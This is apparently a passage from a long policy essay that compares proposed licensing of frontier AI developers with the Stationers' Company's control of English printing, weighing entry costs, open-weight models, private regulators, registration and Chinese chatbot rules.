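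The value of a restriction depends largely on whether it would remove a dangerous capability or only change who supplies it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) notes that Zhipu released its GLM 5.2 model on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Customers who lost access to Anthropic's Fable could download GLM, though the two models were not equally capable. An American licence that open-weight developers could not satisfy would similarly stop an American company from publishing its weights, while Chinese weights stayed online where attackers could use them. The House committee already complains that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.

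This objection is strong against a licence for models that foreign developers already match. It is weaker for a model with a dangerous ability that no public model has, because refusing publication would delay everyone's access to that ability. The delay would last only until another developer caught up, unless governments agreed to apply the same limit. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, since it would be in danger too.

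### Large releases and small developers

Start-ups do not usually train the leading open-weight models, although people often defend open weights on their behalf. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are well-funded developers with large computing clusters. They could probably afford the testing that a licence required, even if they could not meet its conditions on recall or monitoring.

Smaller developers more often build on what these companies release. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* gives two American examples from 2026. Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, and Thinking Machines used K2.5's answers while refining its own model, Inkling. Neither company is tiny, but both saved work by using a model someone else had paid to train. Businesses that train no models also use open weights, and the House committee's investigation included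 Airbnb and DoorDash.

A high compute threshold would exempt most of these developers from the licence, but it would not guarantee them a model to build on. If the licence stopped Meta or Moonshot from publishing weights, a start-up far below the threshold could no longer build on their new models. It could pay a closed developer for access, on terms the developer could change. It could also keep using weights it had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the closed models with each release.

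## Which parts of the Stationers' history apply to AI?

The objections about cost, delay and open weights don't depend on the history of the Stationers' Company. That history strengthens them only if the conditions that turned English press licensing into a protected trade would also hold for AI. Several writers have compared the regulation of printing with that of AI, but mostly to make points that aren't about the Company's monopoly.

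### Published comparisons

*Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025), by a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, makes the most thorough comparison. It follows English press law from the 1470s to the Statute of Anne and finds four patterns. The authorities supported printing until it threatened their interests, then restricted it. The rules came out of dealings between interest groups, including an alliance between the state and the Stationers. Once that alliance existed, only outside disruption could correct its results. Economic power was the main factor in who influenced the rules.

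Cinar concludes that involving a wider range of groups was crucial to preventing monopoly and censorship. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he applies this to AI, saying that today's technology giants influence how governments regulate it, but he does not mention developer licences. In his article, he calls the history a "heuristic lens" for spotting recurring patterns and says it does not offer prescriptions.

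The alliance and the role of money both fit the events of 1586. The advice about participation needs a qualification, because being heard did little for the independent traders of 1693, who lost. The Commons was able to end licensing two years later because it had the power to refuse renewal.

Bruce Yandle makes the most explicit link between the Stationers and developer licences. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he writes that Elizabeth I used "something similar to the licensing control suggested by Altman" when she assigned transferable printing rights to a guild member. But he is describing a royal patent, whereas Altman proposed a licence that several companies could hold at once. The comparison is only a few sentences long, and Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists does not depend on it.

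Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, also thinks licensing would enrich incumbents, but his evidence comes from broadcasting. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcasters gradually shed the public duties attached to their licences while keeping their protected use of the airwaves. Five months later, his *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (Brookings, 2024) cited Pope Leo X's 1515 order against publishing any book without the Church's approval. Wheeler takes the order as an early attempt to oversee a technology's effects instead of the technology itself. But the order was a licensing rule, which makes it an awkward example for an opponent of licensing.

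Other writers use the history of printing to discuss speech or copyright. Ashutosh Jogalekar has applied Milton's *Areopagitica* to AI regulation. Milton is a good source for arguing against official approval but a poor one for arguing about monopoly, because he exempted the Stationers' ownership of copies from his attack. *The AI Attenuation Problem* (Newman, 2025) discusses the history of the English press alongside questions about AI and free speech. *The rise and fall of royal monopolies* (Tercek) uses the royal patents to explain the origins of copyright.

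In these comparisons, only Yandle draws a conclusion about developer licences from the Company's monopoly, and only in a brief passage. Anyone making that argument has to show which features the two systems share.

### The two systems compared

The table compares the Stationers' system at its strictest, after the decree of 1637, with the kind of licence that both *Certified Safe* and Anderljung and colleagues proposed. The last column shows how each difference affects the critics' claim that a licence would protect incumbents.

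| Feature | Printing after 1637 | Proposed developer licence | Effect on the critics' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides entry** | The Company admitted members; bishops chose master printers | A public agency | Weakens it, unless the agency depends on incumbents' advice |
| **Cap on numbers** | Twenty master printers | None | Weakens it greatly |
| **Who enforces** | The Company's wardens and rival printers, backed by Church and royal courts | Public officials, perhaps with private auditors | Weakens it, unless incumbents control the auditors |
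| **Property in the product** | None from the licence, but the same decree enforced entrances and patents | None | Weakens it greatly |
| **Cost of entry without a licence** | Low | Over $100 million for many leading models; far less for followers | Weakens it at the frontier; strengthens it for followers if the licence covers them |
| **Producers covered** | Every lawful printing house | Perhaps 15 companies or fewer, if the threshold is high | Weakens it for small firms; strengthens the worry that a few licence holders could act together |
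| **Appeal** | None against a licenser's refusal; the Company's own court heard trade disputes first | Review by an ordinary court, if the law provides it | Weakens it, but less where delay is costly |

Most of these differences weaken the critics' case. The cap and the property rights matter most, because they would have kept out a printer even if his books were cheap, accurate and harmless. Even with the bishops' approval, he could not print a catechism if Day held the patent, or own a press if all twenty places were full. Nobody has proposed giving one AI company, such as OpenAI, the sole right to make chatbots.

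The comparison also makes the written rules of 1637 look more effective than they were. In 1668, after Parliament had restored the cap, London had nearly twice the legal number of master printers. Cinar warns against assuming that early modern governments enforced their laws as consistently as modern ones do. A modern agency could probably enforce a cap better than Charles II's officials did, so a cap on AI developers might exclude more people than the cap on printers did.

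AI developers may yet acquire something like the Stationers' property rights. Leading developers complain about distillation much as patent holders complained in 1586 about printers who copied a text without paying for it. Both groups describe a real problem, since fewer companies will pay for something that others can copy cheaply.

If a company had to prove that it had not learned from a competitor's model to get a safety licence, the agency would be enforcing private commercial claims as well as safety rules. Star Chamber did much the same in 1566, when its ban on dangerous books also covered books that infringed a patent. The licensing proposals of 2023 were about safety and did not include such a condition.

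The right of appeal is an improvement on 1637, but its value to an AI company depends on how quickly appeals are decided. The Commerce Department kept Fable off the market for 18 days in June 2026, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer. If a newcomer takes a year to win its case, its model may no longer have any buyers.

### Cheap presses and expensive models

Printing did not need much capital. Journeymen opened their own shops after Star Chamber was abolished, and Bristol had a printer within weeks of the Licensing Act's expiry. This speed suggests that the law had been the main barrier to entry.

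Three American AI developers pulled ahead with no licensing statute in force, and cost is an obvious reason. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wrote in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in mid-2025, with further spending to refine and run it. University researchers could not afford to build one. The comparison with printing is therefore weak at the frontier, because a licence cannot exclude companies that already cannot afford the computing.

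The parallel with the Stationers may become stronger as AI costs fall. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) expected any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. Epoch AI's estimate is slower, with a halving every eight months. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in two years at Ball's rate, or in about four and a half years at Epoch's.

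Thousands of companies could then afford to build such a model. If it still needed a licence, the law would be the main barrier to entry, as it was in 1637.

The type of threshold affects how soon this happens. Better training methods can bring a model below a compute threshold, but not below a capability threshold. Ball would avoid part of this problem by regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. That would spare small developers, but it has the same drawback as Anthropic's financial test.

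### Private regulators

In 1643 Parliament relied on the Stationers for their knowledge of the trade. Governments now have a similar problem, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. One proposed solution, licensing private regulators, resembles the Stationers' system more closely than licensing developers does.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the fullest version. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Under their plan, the government would choose a result, such as high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make biological weapons. Private organisations would design tests and apply for a licence to regulate. A group of experts would judge whether each applicant's methods achieved the result. Every frontier developer would then have to hire a licensed regulator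 and follow its requirements.

Developers could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on price and efficiency. The government would audit the regulators' results and could take away their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing by lowering safety standards. Hadfield and Clark think this competition would attract money and engineers to AI testing that public agencies struggle to attract. They also want elected governments, rather than the AI industry, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

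Private regulators that sell no AI would have less reason than the Stationers to keep newcomers out. They gain a customer whenever another developer enters the market, whereas a master printer who searched a rival's shop might gain customers if the shop closed. The exception would be a regulator that earned most of its income from one large developer and did not want to upset it.

The greater danger is that a regulator will be too lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers "cheat on government goals". The Stationers had a similar weakness because they had little to gain from stopping sedition. A regulator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to keep those developers happy, and the public would suffer if its tests were too easy. This would be corrosive capture, which weakens regulation, rather than the entry barrier that critics of licensing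 usually fear.

The main safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. Hadfield argues that a private regulator's market share would fall to zero if it failed, and that capture would probably be no more likely than with a public agency. But the threat works only if developers have another regulator to move to. If there were four frontier developers, and each regulator needed two customers to pay for its research, the market could support only two regulators. If the government closed one, its customers would have to move to the other, which would become a monopoly. Officials might well tolerate poor work to avoid that.

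Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular type of AI. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share, making it easier for companies to switch regulators, and having regulators work in many countries. These measures would help most where many companies supply the AI, as in facial recognition. Frontier AI has so few developers that regulators would have few customers even in a worldwide market.

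The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator in American finance, looks rather like a guild. Its members are securities firms, and it writes their rules and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion shuts a firm out of the market. The Stationers' Court of Assistants had more freedom to manage its trade than FINRA does, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and oversees how it governs itself. According to Hadfield, the 1938 law behind this arrangement allowed for one or more such bodies, but FINRA now has a monopoly on regulating brokers. A law that permits several private regulators may still lead to only one.

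### Who would control them?

Ball offers a voluntary version of the plan. A public commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. The commission would include senior officials and people chosen by Congress and the President. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers could still release models without certification.

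Ball's plan would therefore not close the market to anyone, but it could favor incumbents. A certified incumbent would have legal protection that an uncertified newcomer lacked, and cautious customers might prefer the incumbent for that reason. Ball hopes that separate private bodies would write suitable standards for start-ups and open-weight models. If none did, the voluntary certificate could end up being available only to large developers of closed models.

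If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. It would also punish careful companies along with careless ones, which gives the commission another reason to hesitate to use it.

Ball's suggestions for keeping the private bodies independent address a weakness that the Stationers never fixed. They include making staff sell their financial interests in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience. Under the first of these rules, John Day would have had to give up his patents before he could search printing houses as a warden. The rules have a cost, because they exclude some of the people who know most about frontier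 models. (Ball wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI.)

California has adopted part of this approach. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers, which check companies' internal controls for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would further fragment AI rules.

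The rule against unregistered auditors requires auditors, rather than developers, to hold the kind of occupational licence that Stigler studied. If established auditors came to decide who could join the register, they could keep it small and charge more. Developers would pay the higher fees, which small companies would find harder to afford. Neither bill, as reported, puts auditors in charge of the register, so this is a risk to watch for.

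Other states have moved more slowly. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, and Ball was a fellow there.

### Registration

Hadfield's separate proposal for registering frontier models would require much less of developers. They would tell the government their model's size, how much computation and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks, but they would not have to pass a test or wait for approval. The government would keep the information confidential and use it to work out whether further rules were needed.

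Registration would add a little to F in the entry condition and almost nothing to D, and p would be close to one. It would therefore exclude hardly anybody, as long as officials accepted every complete form.

Hadfield notes that registration has also been used to control who could enter a trade. Guilds with exclusive rights kept records of the members who could exercise them. Unlike the register at Stationers' Hall, an AI register would be open to any developer, and registering one model would not stop anyone from building a similar one.

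The proposed enforcement is closer to the decree of 1637, which made carpenters, typefounders and landlords help the authorities find secret presses. Businesses that bought or paid to use an unregistered model would face penalties. Officials would also have what Hadfield calls an "off-switch", the power to suspend a model's registration, after which its commercial customers would have to stop using it.

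If officials can suspend a model, a filing requirement becomes a power to block. A law that allowed suspension only on evidence of a specified danger, with a quick hearing, would leave developers fairly secure. If officials could suspend a model for any reason, developers would depend on their goodwill almost as much as under a licence.

Foreign open-weight models are the hardest case. Hadfield sees an advantage in requiring foreign developers to register to reach American customers. But if a Chinese developer refused, American businesses might be unable to use its weights lawfully, even though anyone could still download them. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs downloaded weights for its own purposes should have to check the register. She thought open-weight models were too small at the time for this to matter, but the release of models as large as Kimi K3 has made it a practical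 question.

### What would recreate the Stationers' system?

A few design choices could give an AI licence the features that protected the leading Stationers:

- **A limit on licences.** A legislature could set a number, or a backlog of applications could act as one.
- **Incumbents as gatekeepers.** Leading developers might hold seats on the licensing board, choose the auditors or inspect a newcomer's unreleased model.
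- **Private claims enforced by the safety regulator.** A ban on distillation as a condition of the licence is the likeliest example.
- **Vague standards.** A licence that required a model to be "safe", and said no more, would leave applicants as dependent on the licenser as the ban on "offensive" books did.
- **A threshold that never adapts.** As computing gets cheaper, a rule written for a few giants would come to cover ordinary companies.

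The limit and the gatekeepers would do the most harm, because a newcomer could not overcome them by building a safer model. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that vague standards are easier to fix.

Other parts of the Stationers' system did little to protect incumbents, and some would be worth copying. Just as the licenser kept a copy of the text, an AI regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of the model it had tested and check that the company released the same one. It could also publish the name of the official who approved each model. An expiry date would force a legislature to decide periodically whether to keep the licensing law, though it could also let a useful safety law lapse over an unrelated dispute.

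### The limits of one case

Licensing and monopoly went together in the English book trade, which makes the Stationers a tempting example. An example chosen for that reason cannot show how often licensing leads to monopoly. Estimating that would also require studying licensed trades where no monopoly formed.

English history gives some help in separating censorship from limits on competition, because the two did not always operate together. The rules of 1530 and 1643 required licences without capping the number of printers, and the Stationers' almanac monopoly outlived licensing by eighty years. But these examples come from one country and one industry, and the later ones grew out of the earlier system.

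China's security assessments for public chatbots are a modern comparison that is closer to AI. Their purpose is partly censorship, as it was in England, because the services must uphold "core socialist values". Hadfield and Clark describe detailed tests in which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. A company can check whether it meets these standards before it applies.

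The Chinese rules have not produced a guild. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu compete with one another, and none of them licenses or searches the others. This is good evidence that a government can control what AI models say without giving the leading companies a Stationers' monopoly. It is weaker evidence about whether such rules keep new companies out, because all four are well funded and start-ups that gave up are hard to count. China's government also has other ways to watch its companies, including Communist Party organisations inside them, so it needs a guild less than Elizabeth I did.

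The FCC, where Wheeler worked, issues two kinds of permission. Its spectrum licences created what Brookings calls "quasi-monopolies". Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so one company's licence keeps out another. The FCC also sets technical standards for devices that emit radio signals, including a talking Tickle Me Elmo toy, but approving one device does not keep out another.

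A developer licence without a cap would be more like the toy's certificate than the radio station's licence. But it would be far more expensive than the certificate, because testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is much harder than measuring a toy's radio signal. Wheeler gives no figures for how the device standards affected small manufacturers.

An AI licence could favour the largest companies even without creating a guild like the Stationers' Company. The FDA, which approves drugs in America, does not limit the number of drug companies or let them judge one another's products, yet its rules favoured the largest companies in Thomas's study.
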